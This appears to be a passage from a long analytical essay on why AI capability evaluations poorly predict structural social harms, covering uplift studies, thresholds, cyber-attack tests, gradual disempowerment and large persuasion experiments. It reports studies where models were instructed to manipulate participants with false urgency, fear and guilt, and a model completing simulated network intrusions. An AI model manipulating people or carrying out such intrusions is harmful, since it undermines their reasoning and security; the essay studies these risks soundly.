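METR had to decide what counts as an ability before it could report a number. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that every tester makes such decisions, usually without saying so. Someone who reports an average score assumes that all questions are equally informative and that errors are random. Item response theory instead gives more weight to success on hard questions. A third approach lists separate skills and which of them each question requires, and a fourth also allows some skills to depend on others.

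Jo and Wilson applied all four approaches to seven openly available language models, on eight tasks from two benchmarks, with each question phrased in several ways. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model that was equally accurate on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Estimates of social reasoning were much higher under the fourth approach, because it could attribute some of the same wrong answers to a lack of knowledge about the world.

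The study doesn't show which theory is right, and the researchers drew up the map of skills themselves. The agreement on rankings suggests that a plain average is often enough to tell which model is better at a task. The theory matters more for working out what the ability is, or whether a model has enough of it to cause concern. Jo and Wilson propose an "evaluation card" on which testers would state what a higher score means, what they varied and what they held fixed. One objection is that benchmarks are just rough tools for engineers who need quick feedback. Jo and Wilson reply that engineers can keep using them that way, but that stating assumptions clearly helps prevent misreadings when others use the scores to make wider claims.

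### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the world. They give three reasons: many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might fail.

In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. This matters for structural risk because no attacker is involved. A company might make its model warmer because customers like it, and see no reason to reconsider in the usual test results.

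Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want testers to close part of the gap by studying people and models together. They propose three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Dividing the third result by the first gives the uplift ratio:

$$U=\frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people alone}}$$

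If people alone complete 10 percent of a task, the model alone 30 percent, and the two together 40 percent, then $U$ is 4. The two together also did better than the model alone, so people contributed something too. Had the two together reached only 30 percent, the participants might simply have been passing on the model's answers. If people complete none of the task alone but succeed with the model, $U$ is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability.

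The proposal reports no new experiment, but its review of earlier work found that uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had samples that were too small, lacked control conditions, or used methods too different to compare. Better designs won't remove elicitation error, because how much of a model's capability a test draws out depends partly on the participants' skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that most of the experts interviewed thought participants in tests of maximum capability should be trained in using AI or already know how. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that uplift is poorly defined and recommends measuring success at several points in a procedure instead of looking for a single yes or no.

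Studies of structural risks may need to detect smaller effects than studies of weapons risks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest recruiting enough people to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. That may suit weapons, but a 10 percent improvement could change a profession if everyone in it used the model. If people's scores typically vary by half of the average, a study with the 95 percent statistical power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would need fewer than ten people in each group to detect a doubling, but about 650 to detect a 10 percent gain. A study of 1,300 bookkeepers doing bookkeeping would at least be legal and safe to run, unlike one that asked volunteers to build a weapon.

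### Abilities with no moment of arrival

The abilities most likely to feed structural risks are ordinary, useful ones such as writing, planning and coding. These are fairly easy to detect because developers train their models for them and advertise them, the models seldom refuse to use them, and millions of customers look for ways to get more out of the models after release. Despite their doubts about evaluations, Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations can provide early warning about jobs that AI is likely to automate.

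Choosing a threshold is much harder for capabilities that feed structural risks than for biological weapons, where there is at least a rough line between a novice who can't make one and one who can. No single task marks the point at which a model can do a bookkeeper's job, because models take over the work piece by piece and make fewer mistakes with each version.

Users also differ in how much reliability they need. If a model has a 50 percent time horizon of 12 hours and, for simplicity, $\beta = 1$ in the formula above, its horizon is 3 hours at 80 percent reliability and about 7 minutes at 99 percent. An employer who has to pay for errors may want 99 percent, while someone who floods a website with machine-written reviews may accept 50 percent. The model could be far more capable than the reviewer needs and still fall far short of what the employer needs.

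Benchmark scales also don't show where to set a threshold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same amount of additional heat. A higher benchmark score may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, so ten more points could be a trivial gain or a transformative one. Safety benchmarks mostly don't resolve this problem. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on the share of yes-or-no outcomes, such as harmful or harmless. Bengio and colleagues say that setting thresholds is especially hard for risks with wide effects on society, and that there is no established procedure for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

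Even when a threshold is numerical, people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. Anthropic set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year, and said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached it. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that METR estimated progress had become about twice as fast, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR took this to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well to either side.

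## Why does finding a capability not settle what it does to a society?

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) described how developers should test models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The researchers, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, left structural risks out of scope. They wrote that these risks depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with social, political and economic forces, so evaluating the model reveals less about them. One co-author, Dafoe, had helped introduce the structural view four years earlier.

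Shevlane and colleagues consider extreme harms only where someone misuses a model or the model is misaligned. Their examples include war between states, a serious decline in the quality of public debate, and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, any of which could also happen without either. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Under that assumption, testers mainly need to find out what the model can do. They cannot make a similar assumption for structural risks, because nobody knows in advance how employers, voters or rival governments will react.

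### What an absent capability can rule out

Tests would still be valuable if they could rule some structural harms out. Suppose that a harm $H$ can happen only if AI systems have a capability $C$. Its probability is then

$$P(H)=P(C)\times P(H\mid C)$$

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the capability exists, a 4 percent chance of the harm if it does, and no chance of the harm otherwise. The overall chance of the harm is then 2 percent. Proof that the capability exists raises this to 4 percent, and only evidence about society could change it further. An analyst needs no evidence about society to lower the chance to zero if the capability is proven not to exist.

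*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "gate" for the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and "ladder" for the set of resources the actor can use to reach it. AI provides some of those resources. For example, it can produce propaganda in any quantity, but political influence also takes an audience and a platform. If an actor lacks a needed resource and can't replace it, the harm remains infeasible for them.

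This argument requires proof that a capability is absent, which tests are bad at providing. In the earlier hacking example, failing the test lowered the probability that the model had the skill only from 50 to 29 percent. With the numbers above, that would lower the chance of the harm from 2 percent to about 1.2 percent. Evidence of absence is somewhat better for commercially useful abilities, because so many people look for them. If many firms have tried for years to get AI models to run a warehouse and none has succeeded, current models probably can't do it, though the next one might.

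### Harms that don't need the capability

The equation also assumes that the harm cannot happen without the capability, which is false when weaker systems can cause it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, Knight First Amendment Institute) describes the pair's earlier review of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them or what they will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems rely on decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. If such software entrenches discrimination across a country, that harm occurs whether or not the most advanced model passes a test of prediction.

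A system can also do harm because it lacks an ability that its buyers think it has. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing were based partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

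More generally, people act on what they believe AI can do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies the Thomas theorem from sociology, which holds that a belief can have real consequences whether or not it is true. If enough depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Skills could be lost in a similar way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", where firms and individuals stop investing in human abilities they expect machines to replace. If too few people train as accountants for five years, there will be a shortage of accountants even if AI never becomes good enough to do their work.

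Test results can contribute to such beliefs. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a developer who shares results before a release may prompt rivals to rush to release their own models and spend less time on safety. They also worry that evidence of a new offensive ability could encourage investment in weapons programmes.

So the absence of a capability works best for ruling out harms in which AI has to do the work itself and no older or cheaper system would serve, and many structural harms aren't of that kind. When a capability is present, three further gaps separate it from its effect on society.

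### The same ability can push both ways

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, for example with missiles on submarines that the enemy can't find. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe analysts' concern that AI could help states collect and process enough data to track these weapons and perhaps destroy them. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are defensive. A war that began this way might be fought without any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that it remained to be seen how plausible this was.

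A rough calculation shows how loosely better detection is tied to lower security. Suppose that a state has $N$ submarines, and that an enemy finds and destroys each one with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives to retaliate is

$$P(\text{retaliation possible})=1-q^{N}$$

With ten submarines, raising $q$ from 10 to 50 percent hardly matters, because the chance that at least one stays hidden remains above 99.9 percent. Raising $q$ to 90 percent cuts that chance to 65 percent. But if a single breakthrough would expose either the whole fleet or none of it, the chance is only 50 percent when $q$ is 50 percent. A model's score at picking out submarines in sonar recordings is evidence only about $q$, not about the size of the fleet or whether the submarines would all be exposed together. Governments also have to act on their guess at a rival's $q$,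 since the rival won't publish it.

The same ability could also make war less likely. A navy could use the analysis to learn what makes its own submarines detectable. CSIS notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring machine learning for satellite images and inspection data, which might make weapons programmes harder to hide. CSIS also cites research suggesting that AI could help a state reduce the visible traces of such a programme. Which use prevails depends on who adopts the technology first and what they want from it.

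There are public test results for cyber conflict. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level exercises in breaking into systems, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a separate skill, so the institute also built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that this would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

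Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the network's office section, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of the model completed that simulation too, again in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results measure only attack, because nobody was defending the networks and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended business systems once it has access to them, but says it cannot be sure how the model would fare against well-defended ones. It plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time response, which will test attackers better, although each will still pit a model against one particular defence.

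Finding a flaw is also the first step in repairing it. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving defenders powerful tools often shifts the balance in their favour, because they can search their own systems before attackers do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that many analysts feared the balance would shift towards attackers.

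The same AI capability could expose one organisation to attack and leave another safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need 40 days to exploit a newly discovered flaw. The software's maker needs 10 days to write a patch, and customers take another 20 to install it, so they are protected 10 days before the attack is ready. If AI makes both the attackers and the maker's programmers ten times as fast, the attack is ready after 4 days and the patch after 1. Installation still takes 20 days, so customers are exposed for 17. A customer who installs patches within a day is still safe.

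In this example, attackers and defenders gained the same ability at the same time, and it helped attackers only against organisations that were slow to install updates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring the balance between offence and defence in each field instead of offensive ability alone. The institute's figures supply one part of such a measurement. They are most worrying for organisations that update slowly, and finding out how many there are requires a survey.

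### Effects depend on adoption and institutions

Slow patching is an example of a wider delay between what a technology can do and what people do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, a person's or firm's decision to adopt a product, and its diffusion through society, which may require changes to firms, habits and laws. Benchmarks mostly track invention. GPT-4's reported score in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam showed that it could recall and apply legal knowledge. But much of a lawyer's work, such as preparing a court filing, requires judgment on questions with no single right answer, which an exam measures poorly.

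Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to last for decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners found that electric power alone did not save them much. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. With AI, a survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative tools by August 2024, but most used them so seldom that they accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. (A later section takes up newer evidence on work.)

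Institutions influence whether a capability's effects are good or bad, as well as when they occur. When a self-driving car injures someone, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and regulators can revoke the company's licence, as they did with Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. People blame these algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm they cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Meanwhile, competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on them more heavily. Both products use machine learning, and testing how well each one works would not have revealed that self-driving car companies would face consequences for their harms while social media companies mostly would not.

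*Troubling taxonomies in GenAI evaluation*, a short workshop paper, argues that social harms come from interactions between AI, people and social structures, including who holds power, but that evaluations of societal impact rarely explain how these interactions cause harm. It concludes that evaluations based on standard lists of impacts are inherently limited, and proposes starting from governance instead.

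Critics have mainly attacked Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about speed. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks in real organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. Ajeya Cotra asks whether models might instead learn from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get, and then apply those skills to real tasks. In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan answers that strong evidence of this would count against his thesis. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* recalls him saying that he would also change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

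*AI is not normal technology* makes a different objection, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. This is logically correct, since many outcomes could follow a slow start. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their historical examples offer little reassurance about submarines.

The speed of diffusion mostly determines how much warning a test can give. If diffusion takes decades, a test result arrives long before most of the effects. If it takes two years, governments may have little else to go on when they have to act. Either way, the result doesn't show which effects to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor still see risks in slow diffusion. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, concentration of power and the erosion of trust become more important than the catastrophes that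 most safety tests address.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

Studies of people using AI come closer to measuring real effects than tests of the model alone. But their results can still be wrong for society as a whole when one person's use of AI changes other people's outcomes, which statisticians call interference.

In an invented example, 100 equally qualified applicants compete for 20 jobs. A researcher picks 50 of them at random and gives them an AI tool that improves their applications. Of these 50, 13 (26 percent) get a job, compared with 7 (14 percent) of the other 50. The measured gain is 12 percentage points, and the uplift ratio described earlier is 26/14, or about 1.9.

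When everyone gets the tool, there are still 20 jobs for 100 applicants, so the success rate is 20 percent, the same as before anyone had it. The researcher measured the 12-point gap correctly, but only half of it came from users doing better than 20 percent, and the rest came from everyone else doing worse.

It helps to follow the example from the first user to the last. Assume that a user's chance is always 13/7 of a non-user's, as it was in the trial. With $n$ users, the success rates that fill exactly 20 jobs are

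$$r_{\text{others}}=\frac{20}{(100-n)+\frac{13}{7}n},\qquad r_{\text{users}}=\frac{13}{7}\,r_{\text{others}}$$

| Applicants with the tool | Success rate of users | Success rate of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20% |
| 1 | 37% | 20% |
| 50 | 26% | 14% |
| 99 | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 20% | none |

At every stage an applicant does better with the tool than without it, and the last person to hold out has only an 11 percent chance. Everyone has a reason to adopt it, but as a group they gain nothing. If the tool costs $50, they have spent $5,000 without creating a job. Employers may also find that they can no longer learn much from polished applications, and go back to hiring people they know. The problem is structural because one applicant's refusal would change almost none of this.

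The total effect doesn't have to be zero. The tool might help employers match applicants to jobs, and more productive firms might hire more people. Some uses of AI also involve no interference. Someone who uses a model to understand a letter from a hospital takes nothing away from other patients. Interference is worst where people compete for something limited, such as jobs, customers' attention, votes or military advantage, and structural risks tend to arise in these settings.

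A larger trial of the same design would only measure the 12 points more precisely. To find the total effect, the researcher would have to compare whole job markets, some with the tool and some without. Even that comparison would miss effects that spread between markets. For example, applicants everywhere might make the same errors if their tools all relied on the same model.

### Gradual disempowerment

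All three gaps appear in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government. They observe that these systems now serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and pay for work has made up around 60 percent for over a century.

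If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for human work, each firm has a reason to adopt it, and firms that refuse fall behind. People then earn less, so they have less to spend and less influence over what firms produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' work and cooperation less, so it has less reason to listen to them. It could share the profits with its citizens, but they would then depend on it for income and have little leverage over it. Firms could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the process harder to stop. In the extreme case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy looked rich.

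According to Kulveit and colleagues, this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI and without any AI system scheming against people. Each system might do exactly what its user asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, with no single agent causing a defining event. It concludes that much of managing the risk happens downstream of the model, in how society integrates AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

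The extreme version of this risk requires AI that can compete with people in almost every economic role, so it can't happen while AI lacks that ability. But the ability consists of thousands of smaller ones that arrive at different times, and firms and families may stop investing in human skills before AI has them all. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure society directly. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They also call for more capability tests, including tests of whether models can write persuasively or invent new ideologies. They acknowledge that nobody has an outside standard for how well an economy or a state serves people, or knows where the tipping points are.

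Jedlička doubts that society would decline so smoothly. He objects that the feedback in the scenario only makes matters worse and that the public hardly responds, even though technological upheaval has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks that people who expect AI to reach the feared level of ability might act before it does, and that their reaction could slow or redirect the technology.

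Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, and that AI-powered policing might prevent unrest before it spread. Jedlička replies that they treat conflict only in passing. His historical cases support his argument less than they seem to, since he concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also does not specify when resistance succeeds, and he accepts that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

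His criticism counts against the scenario as a forecast, but it also suggests that we can infer even less about a model's effects from its capabilities. If public reaction can change what happens, the same models could have different effects in different countries. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's worker protections and China's state control over the economy might each soften the shock of job losses, while the United States has relied more on voluntary measures.

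## Do tests of persuasion predict effects on public opinion?

Researchers can test persuasion on the kind of people it might affect, which is harder to do with hacking or weapons work. Developers disagree about whether their safety frameworks should cover persuasion. The experiments are now large, and some have followed participants for months, but most measure the effect of a single conversation on a paid participant. How well the results predict effects on public opinion depends on what happens outside that conversation.

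### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then chat with a model that has instructions to argue for the statement, and rate it again. A control group also gives ratings but has no persuasive conversation, or chats about something unrelated to politics. Because chance decides who goes into which group, the difference between the average final ratings estimates the effect:

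$$\text{effect}=\bar{Y}_{\text{persuaded}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose both groups start at 45, the persuaded group ends at 58, and the control group ends at 47. The effect is 11 points, not 13, because the control group rose by 2 points without any persuasion. To see how much of the effect lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

An average shift of 10 points on such a scale could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a tenth of the participants moved from one end to the other. Many of those who moved may have stayed on the same side of the question, so a 10-point shift does not mean that 10 percent of the vote would change.

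Some tests ask raters how persuasive a text seems instead of comparing people's opinions before and after they read it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model as a medium risk for persuasion. Earlier research found that how persuasive a message seems rarely predicts how many minds it changes, so these ratings could overstate or understate a text's actual effect.

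### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, the average shift towards the model's side was 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the initial effect remained.

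The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which worked 27 percent better than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as they could. Techniques that campaigners think highly of, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people worry about tailored propaganda. Using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

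These results make it harder to set a capability threshold, because one that applies only to the most advanced models would miss a small model that has been made more persuasive. The team trained a model to predict which of several draft replies would shift opinion most, and used it to choose the replies of a small, openly available Llama model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to about 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

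The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 62 percent of a newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a Llama model to invent facts made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. More likely, models asked for more facts ran short of good ones. If so, campaigns competing to persuade voters could fill public debate with errors even if none of them wanted to lie.

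### AI against expert persuaders

A team from the AI Security Institute and Oxford then compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026 and since revised) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell the 6,923 participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

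The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The human persuaders also included 19 professional canvassers and 87 ordinary people who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

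| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back to practise against the AI and study what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

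The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In text chat, an AI doesn't have to slow down to human speed, so it keeps the advantage. The advantage may not carry over to doorstep conversations or television debates, which the experiments did not cover.

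The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who first talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. Those who first talked to a canvasser, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but giving away part of an unexpected £1 is an easy decision.

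In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they offered people a new pound and detected no effect from either kind of persuader. In the political experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again after 5 to 10 months. Among them, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and could plausibly be between 0.4 and 3.3. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

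Still, 1.9 points, about a seventh of the initial effect, is more than the earlier study might have suggested would remain. In that study, about 40 percent of the effect survived the first month. If opinions had kept fading at that rate for ten months, only $0.4^{10}$ of the effect, or about one part in ten thousand, would have survived. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and mostly different issues, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small remainder lasts.

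### Does a tendency to manipulate predict success?

Persuasion by argument is often harmless or useful, so Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation separately. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

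The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against a policy. In one version, they told it to use manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt. In another, they gave it the goal without these tactics and told it not to deceive. A third group of participants, the control group, read cards that argued for one side. Because even this group received some persuasion, the effects are hard to compare with those in the other experiments.

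A language model acting as judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of the tested model's replies about public policy when that model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour on that topic. Explicit instructions to manipulate made the model more effective on one measure in finance and one in health.

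Individual tactics gave mixed results too. The model was less likely to succeed in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to succeed where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting.

The model's tendency to manipulate did not consistently predict its success. A developer can count manipulative phrases in transcripts without recruiting anyone, but cannot rely on that count to estimate how well the manipulation works. Measuring success directly takes thousands of people. The developer also cannot recruit them all in one place, because most comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed significant differences. A test on British volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to an Indian election.

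### What the experiments hold fixed

The most important thing that the experiments hold fixed is attention. They pay people to read what the model writes, while a campaign has to find people and keep them interested. A simple way to write the total effect of a single round of conversations is

$$\Delta=r\times a\times k$$

where $r$ is the share of the population that has the conversation, $a$ is the average effect on those people straight afterwards, and $k$ is the fraction of the effect that lasts until it matters, for example on election day. Persuasion experiments measure $a$ and sometimes $k$. They set $r$ to 1 by design.

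Chen and colleagues tried to measure $r$. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 people, but only 73, fewer than 1 in 100, sent the chatbot at least two messages. In their survey experiment, a chatbot had raised support for one immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. From these numbers, they estimate that showing the advertisements to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes, or 0.04 percent of the people reached. This estimate generously assumes that everyone who comes to support the policy votes accordingly.

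They also estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. I would not rely on this comparison because it depends on an uneven assumption.

 

Twelve specialists told Chen and colleagues how much of an effect measured in a survey would remain for a real video advertisement. Their median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest figure for the advertisements but did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median figure, advertising would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot.

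Their chatbot may also have been weaker than it could have been. In the surveys it did no better than real campaign videos, but it was instructed to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport, and it typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about 300 words in a single reply and concentrated on facts. This is another example of the elicitation problem. Better elicitation could change $a$, but it would not make people more willing to start a conversation.

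Each participant in the experiments also hears from only one persuader on one side, whereas a voter in a contested election hears from both sides. If two campaigns use equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel, much as the applicants with the same job-hunting tool gained nothing as a group. Even then, the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that power could shift towards the companies that supply the models, because they could decide which positions their models will argue for. A test of one model's persuasiveness would not reveal that campaigns depend on these companies.

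Finally, the experiments don't include a platform or campaign organisation. A real operation has to get past identity checks and account removals, but it can do things a lone chatbot can't, such as contacting the same person through several accounts or supporting a conversation with advertisements and news stories.

### Evidence from elections and influence operations

Field evidence from before chatbots gives reason to expect small effects. Randomised experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 American presidential election found that political advertisements had a small but detectable effect on voting preferences. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections.

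There is less direct evidence about AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of generative AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 percent of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. In a survey of AI researchers, 79 percent were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. These figures measure concern, which can be high even if AI hasn't changed anyone's vote.

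In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. It said that none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience from using them. The report covered only operations that OpenAI had found, and audience size measures exposure, not changes in opinion. The operations also mostly produced posts and comments, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation with AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message.

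Campaigns and covert operations have since begun using AI for two-way exchanges. As evidence, the 2026 study cites an NPR report from July 2026, a vendor's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and an Anthropic report on misuse from September 2026. These sources establish that the practice exists, but measuring its effect would require comparing the voters contacted with similar voters whom no chatbot had approached.

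Without such a comparison, even an effect that decided an election could go unnoticed. If an operation shifts the vote by 2 percentage points among a tenth of voters, the overall result moves by 0.2 points, which is enough to change the winner of a very close race. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. To detect the shift reliably by comparing polls from before and after the operation, researchers would need to question about a million people each time, and they still couldn't tell whether the operation or other news had caused it. The absence of a visible effect in past elections is therefore much stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones.

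### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

The argument that these tests overstate effects on public opinion depends on how much attention messages get. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that studies focus too much on the effect per person and too little on how many people see a message. In the equation, $r$ varies far more than $a$, so a modestly persuasive message that reaches millions can have more effect than a very persuasive one that reaches hundreds. Propaganda was already cheap and plentiful before AI, and most of it found no audience. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will continue to consume little political news and that durable changes in opinion will remain difficult at scale. They think AI will matter more by making it cheaper for actors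 with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and by letting states build their preferred narratives into the models.

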